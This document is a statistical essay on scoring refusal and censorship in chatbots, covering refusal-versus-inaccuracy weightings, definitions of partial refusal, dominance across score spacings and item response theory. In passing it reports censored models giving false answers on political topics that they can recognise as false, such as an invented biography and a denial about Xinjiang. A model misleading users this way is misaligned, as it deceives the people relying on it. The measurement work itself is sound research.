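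The two rates rank the Chinese models differently. The table gives Pan and Xu's percentages for questions in Chinese, followed by two possible totals. One total counts an inaccurate answer the same as a refusal, and the other counts it as two refusals.

| Model | Refused | Completely inaccurate | Total, counted once | Total, counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60.2 | 8.3 | 68.6 | 76.9 |
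| DeepSeek (temperature 0) | 36.5 | 22.6 | 59.1 | 81.7 |
| Ernie Bot (temperature 0.95) | 32.0 | 17.7 | 49.7 | 67.4 |
| ChatGLM | 9.9 | 8.6 | 18.6 | 27.2 |

Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's output is. BaiChuan has the highest total if an inaccurate answer counts once, and DeepSeek has the highest if it counts twice. To find where they change places, let a refusal count 1 and an inaccurate answer count *w*. BaiChuan's total is 60.234 + 8.324*w* and DeepSeek's is 36.483 + 22.586*w*. The totals are equal when

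*w* = (60.234 − 36.483) / (22.586 − 8.324) = 23.751 / 14.262 ≈ 1.67.

This value is the break-even point, the ratio of the two weights at which both models score the same. DeepSeek is the more censored model if one inaccurate answer counts for more than about 1.67 refusals, and BaiChuan is if it counts for less. A tester could reasonably consider an inaccurate answer about as bad as a refusal, which would rank BaiChuan as more censored, or twice as bad because the user may believe it, which would rank DeepSeek as more censored.

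The calculation requires the refusal and inaccuracy rates to have the same denominator. If the inaccuracy rate covered only replies that were not refusals, DeepSeek's 22.6% would apply to 64% of its replies and BaiChuan's 8.3% to 40%, and the break-even ratio would rise to 2.15. The evidence favours a common denominator. Pan and Xu describe the inaccuracy rate as a percentage of model responses, and their regression of the refusal rate has 2,175 observations, which is 145 prompts for each of 15 combinations of model and temperature. The regression for inaccuracy has 1,885, or 145 prompts for each of 13 combinations, because they left out the two Llama models over translation problems. No other observations are missing, but some probably would be if the denominator excluded refusals, since a model that refused a prompt every time would have no inaccuracy rate for it. If the denominator is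 the same, 21% of BaiChuan's replies that were not refusals were completely inaccurate, compared with 36% of DeepSeek's.

The break-even ratio of 1.67 is still uncertain. It rises to about 1.8 when DeepSeek is run at a temperature of 0.7. The gap in inaccuracy between two models also has a standard error of roughly 3.4 percentage points. Moving that gap by two standard errors in either direction, while holding the refusal gap fixed, gives ratios from about 1.1 to 3.2.

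Ordinary error is another source of doubt. Pan and Xu note that inaccurate replies can come from filtering or from hallucination, in which a model that has seen little about a subject confidently invents facts. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that refused none of the questions, was completely inaccurate 6.2% of the time. Subtracting 6.2 points from both Chinese models' rates as ordinary error leaves the break-even ratio at 1.67, because the gap between them stays the same. But the two models may make ordinary errors at different rates. If ordinary error accounted for 5 points of the gap, the ratio would be 2.56.

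Some false statements evidently reflect more than ignorance. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* tested two Qwen3 models on 90 questions about censored topics, each paired with known facts. A censored model asked to classify its own replies as true or false did nearly as well as an upper bound set with an uncensored model. A model that can pick out its own false statements has at least some of the relevant knowledge. Techniques that drew more truthful answers from these models also worked on a later DeepSeek model, though this does not establish what caused the errors Pan and Xu recorded.

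The four-category scale is easier to defend when falsehoods are rare. In Lipphardt and colleagues' audit of more than 700,000 replies, two AI judges agreed that a reply was factually wrong in 1.4% to 6.9% of cases, depending on the model. If a tester moved all of those replies from 0 to 3, no model's average would rise by more than 0.069 × 3 = 0.21. Two models whose averages differ by more than this would keep their order however the tester scored falsehoods. This defence works well for prompts like those in the audit, which covered hate speech, religion and sexuality as well as politics. It is weaker for questions about Chinese politics alone, because at DeepSeek's inaccuracy rate of 22.6%, the same change could add as much as 0.68.

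### Two meanings of "partial"

Studies disagree about the middle of the scale as well as the top. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, define a partial refusal as a reply that complies but adds a disclaimer, ethical remarks or some element of refusal. In their example, a user asks for an essay on why Canadians should not hold significant roles in technology firms, and the model produces the arguments after a disclaimer that it does not intend to perpetuate stereotypes. Li and colleagues, who label a reply by what it delivers, would call that full compliance and keep "partial" for an unfinished task. Lipphardt and colleagues use a class called soft moderation, which includes excessive disclaimers, incomplete answers, evasions and false information.

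| Reply | Khorramrouz and Levy | Li and colleagues | Lipphardt and colleagues | Four-category scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole task, with a long disclaimer | partial refusal | full compliance | soft moderation | 0 |
| Half the task, with no disclaimer | no clear label | partial compliance | soft moderation | 1 |

A model that did everything users asked but always added a disclaimer would have a partial rate of 100% under the first definition and 0% under the second. Pooling the two kinds of "partial" therefore counts cautious answers and incomplete answers as the same thing.

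Soft moderation can include disagreement. When Lipphardt and colleagues sent models the statement that gay people are a burden to society, Gemini 2.0 Flash replied that it strongly disagreed and explained why. The researchers count this as soft moderation because the user appeared to want agreement, not a debate. But the reply seems to withhold nothing except agreement, so counting it as moderation seems to assume that the user was entitled to agreement.

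Their classes also overlap. For prompts about sexuality, 21.8% of replies counted as hard moderation (complete refusal) and 41.0% as soft, but only 42.5% counted as either. About 20% of replies, including nearly all the refusals, must therefore have had both labels. The researchers show these replies as hard only, to avoid counting them twice. This is sensible for a chart, but it gives refusal priority over anything else in the reply. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) avoids the problem by covering only explicit refusals, on the grounds that historical revisionism and selective framing do not map directly onto refusals. This restriction makes the category unambiguous, but the study cannot detect a model that gives false answers instead of refusing.

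### Action, reason and wording

Li and colleagues instead draw on pragmatics, the study of how people use language in context, and code each reply in separate layers. The first layer is the compliance label, which they call the action. The second is the rationale, which may be absent or may cite ethics, the developer's policy or the model's own incapacity. The third is the wording, which covers whether the refusal is explicit or implicit and whether it includes features such as an apology or an alternative. They code the rationale and the wording only for non-compliant replies, so they have to label compliance first.

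They applied it to 3,200 replies to harmful prompts, 200 from each of 16 models. The models did not comply in 77% of cases. Of those replies, 90% refused explicitly and 10% implicitly, and 70% gave an ethical reason while 23% gave none. In 39%, the model did not do what the user asked but gave substantive alternative help. A judge using the four-category scale would struggle to classify an explicit refusal followed by useful material on something else, because it fits the descriptions of both refusal and evasion. These percentages come from harmful requests and would not carry over to political questions, but the same combination can easily arise there. For example, a model might say it cannot discuss the Tiananmen protests and then offer a history of the square.

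The four-category scale switches from one of these layers to the other partway up. Labels 0 and 1 differ in action, meaning how much of the answer the user gets. Labels 2 and 3 are both non-compliance and differ mainly in wording, meaning whether the model admits to declining. The action layer has its own order, because a whole answer contains any part of it. A tester could merge evasions with refusals and score full, partial and no delivery as 0, 1 and 2. That order is easy to defend if only true and relevant content counts as delivered, but the score would ignore whether the model was open about declining.

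### What a partial order leaves

A tester who cares about both content and openness can still rank some pairs of categories but not others. This kind of ranking is called a partial order. It has to be consistent, so if X withholds at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then X withholds at least as much as Z. An ordinary ranking, or total order, also requires every pair to be comparable.

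Suppose, for example, that one reply withholds at least as much as another when it delivers no more of the relevant facts and is no more open about what is missing. A full answer withholds less than any other reply. A refusal delivers fewer facts than an answer with omissions but is more open, so the two cannot be ranked. An evasion that delivers no facts withholds more than a refusal, because it is less open. This reverses their order on the four-category scale. The invented biography of Liu Xiaobo also withholds more than a refusal, for the same reason. Qwen's denial about Xinjiang cannot be ranked against a refusal, because it is less open but mentions the allegation. A tester may reject openness as a criterion, but would then need another reason to separate evasions from refusals, such as evidence that evasions deliver some relevant facts.

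A more cautious tester might keep the original four categories in order and place falsehoods above omissions, without ranking them against evasions or refusals. This allows three total orders, with falsehoods just below evasions, between evasions and refusals, or above refusals. If a comparison of two models comes out the same in all three, the tester doesn't have to choose among them. Dominance deals with unknown spacing in a similar way.

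In Pan and Xu's figures, DeepSeek has higher rates of both refusals and inaccurate answers than Ernie Bot, so its total is higher for any positive *w*, although both gaps are under 5 percentage points and either could be due to sampling error. The order of BaiChuan and ChatGLM is more secure in practice. BaiChuan refused six times as often and was inaccurate only 0.3 points less often, so ChatGLM would score as more censored only if one inaccurate answer were worse than about 155 refusals. BaiChuan's rank against the other two depends on much more ordinary values of *w*, because DeepSeek overtakes it at 1.67 and Ernie Bot at about 3.0.

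## When a comparison of averages holds whatever the spacing

A tester who has settled the order of the four categories but doesn't know the spacing between them can still compare the averages of some pairs of models, because the same model has the higher average under every spacing. A short calculation identifies those pairs.

### The average as a sum of steps

The four categories can have any increasing values *v*₀, *v*₁, *v*₂ and *v*₃, with steps *s*₁ = *v*₁ − *v*₀, *s*₂ = *v*₂ − *v*₁ and *s*₃ = *v*₃ − *v*₂ between neighbours. An answer with omissions has the value *v*₀ + *s*₁, an evasion has *v*₀ + *s*₁ + *s*₂, and a refusal has *v*₀ + *s*₁ + *s*₂ + *s*₃. So *s*₁ appears in the total once for every answer with omissions, evasion or refusal, *s*₂ once for every evasion or refusal, and *s*₃ once for every refusal.

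Let *P*₁, *P*₂ and *P*₃ be the cumulative shares, meaning the shares of responses at or above categories 1, 2 and 3. Dividing the total by the number of responses gives

mean = *v*₀ + *s*₁*P*₁ + *s*₂*P*₂ + *s*₃*P*₃.

Subtracting one model's mean from another's removes *v*₀:

difference in means = *s*₁Δ*P*₁ + *s*₂Δ*P*₂ + *s*₃Δ*P*₃,

where each Δ*P* is the difference between the two models' cumulative shares at that category. The data fix the three differences, and the tester chooses the three steps. For models A, B and C, whose label shares appeared with the two codings above, the figures are as follows.

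| Cumulative share | A | B | C | C − B | B − A | C − A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission or worse | 40% | 70% | 80% | +10 | +30 | +40 |
| Evasion or refusal | 35% | 35% | 55% | +20 | 0 | +20 |
| Refusal | 30% | 5% | 20% | +15 | −25 | −10 |

With the coding 0, 1, 2, 5, for example, the steps are 1, 1 and 3. C's lead over B is 0.10 + 0.20 + 3 × 0.15 = 0.75, which matches the difference between their means of 1.95 and 1.20.

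All three entries in the C − B column are positive, as are the steps, so C has the higher mean under any increasing set of values. C dominates B, meaning that C's cumulative share is at least as high as B's at every category and higher at one or more.

The converse also holds. If one model's cumulative share is lower at some category, a tester can make the step into that category large enough, and the other steps small enough, that the large step determines which mean is higher. C has a higher mean than A under both codings so far, but A refuses more often. With the values 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 1.02, the difference in means, C − A, is 0.004 + 0.002 − 0.100 = −0.094, so A has the higher mean. One model therefore has the higher mean under every increasing set of values exactly when it dominates the other.

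Lehmann (1955) worked on this result in statistics, and Quirk and Saposnik (1962) and Hadar and Russell (1969) brought it into economics to compare gambles. A gamble that dominates another is better for anyone who prefers more money to less, however much each extra pound is worth to that person. Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, prove the version for survey answers. The effect on the mean keeps the same direction however the answers are renumbered if and only if the effects on all the cumulative shares have the same sign.

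The identity also limits how large a difference can be. If a full answer scores 0 and a refusal scores 1, the three steps add up to 1, so the difference in means is a weighted average of the three differences in cumulative shares. C's mean must therefore exceed B's by between 10% and 20% of the length of the scale. B's mean minus A's could be anywhere from −25% to +30% of that length.

A tester with only a partial order can use the same reasoning but must make more comparisons. Adding falsehoods to the scale makes five categories. If these have a single order, the tester must compare four cumulative shares. To cover the three orders described earlier, the tester must compare six shares, including those of falsehoods alone, refusals alone, and the two together.

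### Break-even ratios

The middle difference between A and B is zero, so their order depends only on the first and last steps. B's mean is higher when 0.30*s*₁ exceeds 0.25*s*₃, that is, when the last step is less than 1.2 times the first (the break-even ratio). If an omission scores 1 and an evasion 2, the models tie when a refusal scores 3.2. The usual score of 3 is slightly below that, so B's mean is higher.

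A and C have equal means when *s*₃ = 4*s*₁ + 2*s*₂. If the first two steps are equal, A has the higher mean only when the last step is more than six times as large as either. A refusal would then have to count for more than 8 when an omission counts for 1 and an evasion for 2. Neither pair shows dominance, but ranking C over A is much safer than ranking B over A.

If a full answer is fixed at 0 and a refusal at 1, the two middle values can be any increasing pair between them. A has a higher mean than B in 45% of the space of possible pairs, and a higher mean than C in 7% of it. These percentages show how much of the range of possible opinion about spacing is consistent with each ranking. They aren't probabilities, since no one has a reason to treat all spacings as equally likely.

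A tester who can defend some limits on the spacing can settle certain crossings. Suppose no step is more than twice as large as any other. The least favourable case for C against A then has steps of 1, 1 and 2, and C still leads by 0.40 + 0.20 − 0.20 = 0.40. The same limit doesn't settle the comparison of A and B, because the last step could still be anywhere from half to twice the size of the first.

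Limiting the shape of the scale can settle more comparisons. Suppose each step is no larger than the one before it, so that going from a full answer to an omission matters most and going from an evasion to a refusal matters least. Then one model's mean is at least as high as another's if the running totals of the differences between them are never negative. The running totals are 30, 30 and 5 for B − A, and 40, 60 and 50 for C − A, so A has the lowest mean of the three. Economists call the corresponding condition for gambles second-order dominance.

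There is a fair case for this shape, since the earlier doubts about whether a refusal is worse than an evasion also support keeping the last step, between evasion and refusal, small. A tester who thinks most evasions contain something useful will want a larger step, and could check by reading a sample of evasions.

Research on happiness provides a real example of a break-even ratio. The Easterlin paradox is the finding that a country can grow richer over decades without its people reporting more happiness. Kaiser and Vendrik reanalysed American survey answers from 1973 to 2006, in which people called themselves "not too happy", "pretty happy" or "very happy". As income per head rose, the shares in both outer categories fell. If the steps between answers are treated as equal, average happiness fell slightly. It rose if the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" is more than 2.11 times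 the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy", which Kaiser and Vendrik concede may be plausible.

But the evidence for either direction is weak. With equally spaced scores, the fall was smaller than its standard error. Kaiser and Vendrik found no spacing that produced a statistically significant rise, and they found a significant fall only when they scored the answers 1, 2 and 5.43.

### When a category covers a range

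So far we have averaged category values, but testers usually want to know the average amount that a model withholds. A single category can cover a wide range of amounts. For example, an answer with omissions may lack one important fact or nearly all of them.

Suppose two new models, D and E, give 100 responses each. D gives 60 full answers and 40 with omissions, and E gives 50 of each, so E dominates D. If D's incomplete answers leave out three-quarters of the key facts on average and E's leave out one-quarter, D withholds 30% of the key facts overall and E only 12.5%. The scores can't reflect this difference under any spacing, because every spacing gives D's omissions the same value as E's.

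Economists have argued about this problem for years, again over happiness. In *Revisiting the evidence for cardinal treatment of ordinal variables*, Schröder and Yitzhaki (2017) objected that averages and regressions of satisfaction scores treat ordinal scores as cardinal. Their 2015 working paper derives the identity above for a continuous quantity. The sum over steps becomes an integral of the scale's slope at each level times the gap between the two groups' cumulative distributions at that level. If the distributions cross anywhere, some increasing scale reverses the ranking. A survey, however, shows the distributions only at the boundaries between categories.

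Kaiser and Vendrik think that Schröder and Yitzhaki wrongly treat the reported score in their proof as a smooth function of true happiness, when it jumps from one category to the next. On their analysis, dominance in the categories is enough for a comparison of averages to hold. They are right about the average of the reported scores, but a conclusion about the average of the underlying quantity requires more.

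Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, pressed that further point, and concluded that the conditions for ranking two groups' average happiness without extra assumptions are unlikely ever to hold. Bond and Lang's 2016 draft contains an example that shows why:

| Answer | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Very happy | 20% | 28% |
| Pretty happy | 60% | 53% |
| Not too happy | 20% | 19% |

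Group B dominates in the categories. If happiness follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) in each group, and the boundaries between the answers are at 0 and 1, the shares imply a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.59 for group A, and a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.68 for group B. Because group B is more spread out, it has more people at the very bottom as well as at the top, and the two distributions cross at about the 13th percentile.

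If happiness is only ordinal, a researcher may stretch the bottom of the scale. Bond and Lang do this by replacing each happiness value *x* with −*e*^(−*cx*), which keeps everyone in the same order and stretches the low end more as *c* grows. In their example, the ranking of the means reverses once *c* passes about 1.75. They regard values of *c* up to 2 as plausible because happiness would then be no more skewed than income. They also prove that if two groups both follow bell curves, some stretching of the scale always reverses the ranking of their means unless their standard deviations are exactly equal.

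Changing the spacing of a scale can change rankings a lot. Bond and Lang ranked 57 countries by average happiness, and Ghana was among the top five when they assumed that happiness followed a bell curve in each country. Ghana came first when they stretched the top of the scale with *c* = 2, and 55th when they stretched the bottom by the same amount.

Ranking two groups' averages without assuming anything about the shapes of their distributions requires a very strict condition. For three categories, Bond and Lang (2018), in the empirical appendix to *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, require that the happier group has nobody in the lowest category, that the other group has nobody in the highest, and that the happier group's share in the highest category is at least the other group's share in the middle one. These requirements allow for the worst case, in which everyone in the happier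 group is at the very bottom of their category and everyone in the other group is at the very top of theirs. Bond and Lang checked nine well-known findings, and none met the condition.

Refusals are a somewhat easier case than happiness. If the quantity is the share of key facts that a reply leaves out, a full answer leaves out none and a refusal leaves out all, so the outer categories have fixed values instead of open-ended ranges. Only omissions and evasions cover a range. That range still matters, as models D and E show, but no assumption about a model's refusals can push its average towards infinity.

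The difference in the average amount withheld is the sum of two parts. The first is the identity above, with the second model's average amount in each category as the category values. The second is the difference between the two models' averages within each category, weighted by the first model's share in that category and summed over the categories. If the first model dominates, the first part is positive, and the conclusion holds as long as we also assume that the second part is not negative enough to cancel it. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in an earlier version of *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, state essentially this condition for regressions and call it favourable within-category heterogeneity.

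There is some evidence that the condition holds for happiness. The current version of *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2026) reports a survey that asked people for both a category and a position on a continuous scale, and the two kinds of answer gave almost the same regression results. A refusal tester can check more directly by counting the key facts in a random sample of each model's incomplete answers. If D's incomplete answers contained far fewer key facts than E's, the tester would have to abandon the ranking by categories or split the omission category in two.

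### How often plausible spacings reverse a result

Bond and Lang argue that renumbering the answers can reverse a result, and Kaiser and Lepinteur tested how likely such reversals are. They reran 1,610 regressions from 73 published papers on wellbeing, with 28,522 estimated effects. About 60% of the effects changed direction under at least one renumbering that kept the answers in order. The figure fell to about 25% when they allowed only renumberings that resemble how people use such scales.

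Kaiser and Lepinteur measure how uneven a spacing is as the standard deviation of the step sizes divided by the largest possible standard deviation. Equal steps score 0, and a scale with all its length in one step scores 1. To find out which values are realistic, they asked people in Britain and the United States to rate their lives from 0 to 10 and then move sliders until the gaps between the numbers matched what they had meant. The sliders started in random positions so that nobody would just accept an even spacing. The average unevenness was 0.17 among those who passed the checks, about a third said they had meant equal steps, and very few exceeded 0.5. Most of the other methods gave lower values, so Kaiser and Lepinteur treat 0.15 to 0.20 as the plausible range.

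Most of the 28,522 effects are for background variables that the papers never printed, and many of these are close to zero, so their direction reverses easily. Among the effects that the papers discuss and that were significant at the 5% level, hardly any changed direction within the plausible range. The relative sizes of effects were much less stable.

Kaiser and Lepinteur also give a formula for the least uneven spacing that brings a difference to zero. Applied to the three models, it gives these results:

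| Pair | Unevenness needed for a tie | Values at the tie, with refusal at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.05 | 0, 0.91, 1.91, 3 |
| A and C | 0.57 | 0, 0.08, 0.95, 3 |
| B and C | no spacing produces a tie | none |

By the wellbeing standard, we can reliably rank A against C but not against B. For A to overtake C, an answer that leaves out the killing at Tiananmen Square would have to add almost nothing to the censorship score.

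The standard may not transfer to refusals, because it describes people rating themselves on eleven numbered points. A judge choosing between "evasion" and "refusal" picks a name rather than a number, and the names don't imply equal steps. Kaiser and Vendrik note that people seem to depart further from equal steps when a scale has as few as three answers. The coding 0, 1, 2, 5 has an unevenness of 0.40. A coding that gives evasions and refusals the same value has an unevenness of 0.50, and a tester who cares only about content might well choose it. Neither coding is absurd, but both are far outside the range for wellbeing.

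The two sides also use "plausible" differently. Bond and Lang call an assumption about happiness plausible if it resembles the distribution of something familiar, such as income, while Kaiser and Lepinteur call it plausible if people report using the scale in the way it assumes. People's reports seem to be better evidence because they are about the scale itself. A refusal tester could collect similar reports by showing users pairs of replies and asking how much worse one is than the other, though the answers would probably vary with what the users wanted to know.

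### Dominance in a sample

The shares in a test are estimates from a limited number of responses, and a dominance that appears in the sample may not hold in the long run. With 100 independent responses from each model, the differences between C and B have these standard errors:

| Cumulative share | C − B (points) | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission or worse | 10 | 6.1 | 1.64 |
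| Evasion or refusal | 20 | 6.9 | 2.90 |
| Refusal | 15 | 4.6 | 3.29 |

To claim dominance, the tester must show that all three differences are positive. A suitable test takes as its null hypothesis that at least one difference is zero or negative, and rejects it only if every difference passes its own one-sided test at the 5% level. This needs no correction for multiple testing, because a false claim requires a difference that is zero or negative to pass its test, which happens at most 5% of the time. The ratio of each difference to its standard error must exceed 1.645, so the claim that C dominates B narrowly fails. With 400 responses from each model, the smallest ratio would be 3.3 and the claim would pass easily.

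To report the sizes of the differences, a tester needs intervals that hold for all three at once. The simplest method gives each difference a 98.3% interval, so the chance that any interval misses the true difference is at most 5%. At 400 responses each, the interval for C's lead in omissions or worse would run from 3 to 17 points.

Assuming dominance and then looking for evidence against it would be a mistake. C and A cross because A refuses 10 percentage points more often, but with 100 responses each, that gap is also only 1.64 standard errors. A tester who began by assuming that C dominates A would therefore keep the assumption for lack of data. Bond and Lang warn of a similar error with standard deviations: failing to reject the hypothesis that two are equal never establishes that they are. The crossing in Kaiser and Vendrik's happiness data is uncertain too, because any reversal depends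 on a fall in the "not too happy" share that was not significant.

Statistical significance can also change with the spacing. In Kaiser and Lepinteur's collection, about 85% of the discussed effects with *p*-values between 0.01 and 0.05 lost significance under some spacing in the plausible range. Of those with *p*-values below 0.001, 95% stayed significant at the 5% level under every spacing. A tester who reports that one model's average is "significantly higher" on the 0 to 3 coding should therefore not rely on a *p*-value of 0.03.

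These standard errors assume that all the responses are independent, but both models usually answer the same prompts. The tester can allow for this by drawing prompts at random with replacement, keeping both models' labels for each prompt together, and recalculating the three differences many times. If the models tend to withhold on the same prompts, the standard errors will be smaller than those in the table. Differences on small benchmarks will still be imprecise. With sixty responses per model, as in the ChinaBench snapshot, the standard error of a difference between two independent shares near one-half is 9 percentage points.

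Break-even ratios also have sampling error. With 100 independent responses each for A and B, a 95% interval for the ratio of 1.2 runs from about 0.5 to 2.6. With 10,000 responses each, it narrows to 1.11 to 1.29. The tester would then know fairly precisely how large the last step must be for A to overtake B, but would still need another source to find out its actual size.

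## What item response theory says about the sum score

Item response theory is a family of statistical models that psychologists developed for exams. It treats an AI model's labels as evidence of an underlying trait, whereas comparing averages under every possible spacing treats the labels themselves as the thing of interest. On an exam, test takers answer items, and an ability that nobody observes, called a latent trait, makes right answers more likely. In refusal testing, the prompts are the items, the AI models are the test takers, and the latent trait is a tendency to withhold. If one such trait drives the labels, the theory shows how much information about it a tester keeps by adding the labels up.

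### From trait to label

The early theory mostly covered items marked right or wrong. Samejima (1969), in *Estimation of Latent Ability Using a Response Pattern of Graded Scores*, extended it to items with ordered grades. Her graded response model gives the probability that a reply to a given prompt gets label *k* or a higher one:

P(label ≥ *k*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*ₖ)))

- *θ* (theta) is the model's value on the latent trait. It is the same for every prompt, and a higher value means a stronger tendency to withhold.
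- *b*ₖ is the threshold for label *k*, the trait value at which a model has an even chance of getting label *k* or higher. With labels 0 to 3, each prompt has three thresholds in increasing order.
- *a* is the prompt's discrimination, which sets how steeply the probability rises as *θ* passes a threshold.
- exp(*x*) is the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*.

The probability of a particular label is the difference between two neighbouring values of the formula. Samejima also assumes local independence, meaning that among models with the same *θ*, the label on one prompt is independent of the label on another. The probability of a set of labels is then the product of their separate probabilities.

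For a prompt with *a* = 1.5 and thresholds at −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, the expected label is the sum of the three cumulative probabilities, just as an average on the 0 to 3 coding is the sum of three cumulative shares.

| *θ* | Omission or worse | Evasion or refusal | Refusal | Expected label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 1.90 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 2.56 |
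| 3 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 2.88 |

*θ* increases by one unit per row, but the expected label rises by 0.81, then 0.66, then 0.32, because no label can exceed 3.

Suppose that switching from English to Chinese prompts raises *θ* by 1 in two models, from 0 to 1 in one and from 2 to 3 in the other. A tester who looked only at scores would report that the language affects the more open model about two and a half times as strongly. This is Loftus's objection about memory, applied here to a specific curve. Prompts with a wide range of thresholds reduce the distortion. With ordinary items, the curve relating *θ* to the expected total is nearly straight in the middle and bends towards the ends.

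### When the total is enough

A statistic is sufficient for *θ* if, once a tester knows it, the rest of the data add nothing about *θ*. The sum score is sufficient in the partial credit model, which comes from Masters (1982), in *A Rasch Model for Partial Credit Scoring*. That model compares each label with the one just below it:

P(label = *k*) / P(label = *k* − 1) = exp(*θ* − *δ*ₖ)

Here *δ*ₖ (delta) is the trait value at which a reply is equally likely to get label *k* or label *k* − 1, and each prompt has its own three values. Multiplying these ratios together, starting from label 0, gives

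P(label = *k*) = exp(*kθ* − *δ*₁ − … − *δ*ₖ) / *D*,

where *D* is whatever makes the four probabilities add up to 1. For a whole set of prompts, local independence lets the tester multiply these expressions. The terms that contain both the labels and *θ* then combine into exp(*θ* × total). Everything else depends on the labels without *θ*, or on *θ* without the labels. Two models with the same total on the same prompts must therefore get the same estimate of *θ*, whichever prompts they refused.

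*Some Considerations on the Partial Credit Model*, by Verhelst and Verstralen, argues that it is unjustified to read the *δ* values as the difficulties of successive steps. If this is right, that reading gives no reason to use the model for the chain of decisions to refuse, evade or omit. The paper also discusses a separate model for responses that do proceed in steps.

The graded response model has no such factorisation, since each label's probability is a difference between two curves. Even with two prompts identical to the one above, a model with two omissions and a model with one full answer and one evasion both total 2, but the best estimate of *θ* is 0 for the first and −0.12 for the second. That difference is too small to matter, but unequal discrimination produces much larger ones.

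Suppose two prompts both have thresholds at −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, but one is sharp (*a* = 2) and the other is blunt (*a* = 0.5). As *θ* rises from −1 to 2, the probability of a refusal rises from under 1% to 73% on the sharp prompt, but only from 22% to 56% on the blunt one. Two new models, F and G, each refuse one prompt and answer the other in full. The last column uses the partial credit model with *δ* values equal to these thresholds.

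| Model | Sharp prompt | Blunt prompt | Total | *θ*, graded response | *θ*, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| G | 0 | 3 | 3 | −1.2 | 0.5 |

With only two prompts, the graded response estimates have standard errors of about 1.2, so the example illustrates the arithmetic but can't be used to rank real models. Jo and Wilson (2025) likewise note in *Position* that two models with equal accuracy on a right-or-wrong benchmark can get different ability estimates if their errors fall on items with different discriminations.

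Samejima responded by using the whole pattern of labels. Computing was already cheap in 1969, and she saw no reason to restrict the model just to make the total sufficient. Followers of the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, however, whose model for right-or-wrong items gives every item the same discrimination, value the restriction because it lets them compare test takers by their totals alone.

For safety benchmarks, the data favour Samejima. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted item response models to eight benchmarks, using responses from up to 192 language models. Most test whether a model refuses harmful requests, and each response counts as either safe or unsafe. Discrimination varied roughly tenfold within every benchmark, and statistical tests rejected equal discrimination on all eight. An unweighted count of refusals therefore loses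 some information. When there are only two labels, weighting each prompt by its discrimination avoids this loss.

The plain count may lose only a modest amount of precision. Suppose the prompts' discriminations are spread evenly between 0.3 and 3, and the model under test has an even chance of refusing each prompt. The plain count is then 82% as efficient as the best weighted count, so using it loses about as much precision as discarding 18% of the prompts. A tester can usually make up for this by writing more prompts.

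The partial credit model spaces the labels equally, at 0, 1, 2 and 3, because a rise in *θ* raises the odds of each label over the one below by the same factor. If it raised the log-odds of refusal over evasion three times as fast as those of the other two steps, the sufficient total would use 0, 1, 2 and 5. With enough tested models, a tester could check which set of values fits better. But the better-fitting values would show only how strongly each label indicates the trait, so a refusal could strongly indicate a restrictive model and still do the user no more harm than an evasion.

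### Whether a higher total means a higher trait

Most censorship scores are used only to rank models, which requires a weaker condition than sufficiency. Suppose the graded response model holds and all models answer the same prompts. A model with a higher *θ* is then more likely to reach each label on every prompt, so all its expected cumulative shares are higher too. This is dominance, so the models' expected average scores keep the same order however the labels are spaced. If one trait does drive the labels this way, the choice of spacing can change the ranking only through sampling error.

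This also gives a test of the assumption. Model B's responses were at omission or worse 30 percentage points more often than model A's, but A refused 25 percentage points more often than B. With 100 independent responses from each model, both gaps are more than four standard errors. If both models answered the same prompts, no two values of *θ* could produce gaps in opposite directions, so a single trait of this kind cannot describe both models.

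In practice the tester sees the total and has to infer the trait. For items with two labels, Grayson (1988) proved that this inference is safe under weak assumptions. One trait must drive the responses, the responses must be locally independent, and the probability of the higher label must never fall as the trait rises. The curve relating that probability to the trait can otherwise have any shape. Under these assumptions, for any trait value *t*, the share of test takers above *t* is at least as large among those with a higher total as among those with a lower one. Hemker and colleagues (1997) called this stochastic ordering of the latent trait by the sum score. It is the same dominance relation as before, applied to the trait distributions of groups with different totals.

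With more than two labels, the guarantee holds in the partial credit model but can fail in the graded response model. For example, suppose models either refuse a blunt prompt (*a* = 0.5, with all three thresholds almost exactly at 0) or answer it in full. On a sharp prompt (*a* = 3, with the first threshold at 0 and the others too high to reach), they either omit key facts or answer in full. Half the models have *θ* = −1 and half have *θ* = 1.

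| Total | Blunt prompt | Sharp prompt | Share of these models with *θ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 92% |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 8% |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 97% |

Most models with a total of 3 have the lower trait value, and most with a total of 1 have the higher one. This happens because the refusal adds three points but hardly indicates the trait, while the omission adds one point and indicates it strongly.

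Failures this bad seem to be rare on realistic tests. Van der Ark (2005) simulated data from a variety of statistical models for graded items, and Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom (2024) report in *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics’ Greatest Accomplishment* that totals usually gave the correct order, with minor exceptions between neighbouring or nearly neighbouring totals. Van der Ark and Bergsma (2010) proved a weaker property for a wide range of these statistical models. If a tester splits the test takers at any total, the group above the split has a stochastically higher trait than the group below. The example above has this property, since 38% of the models that total 0 or 1 have the higher trait value, compared with 62% of those that total 3 or 4.

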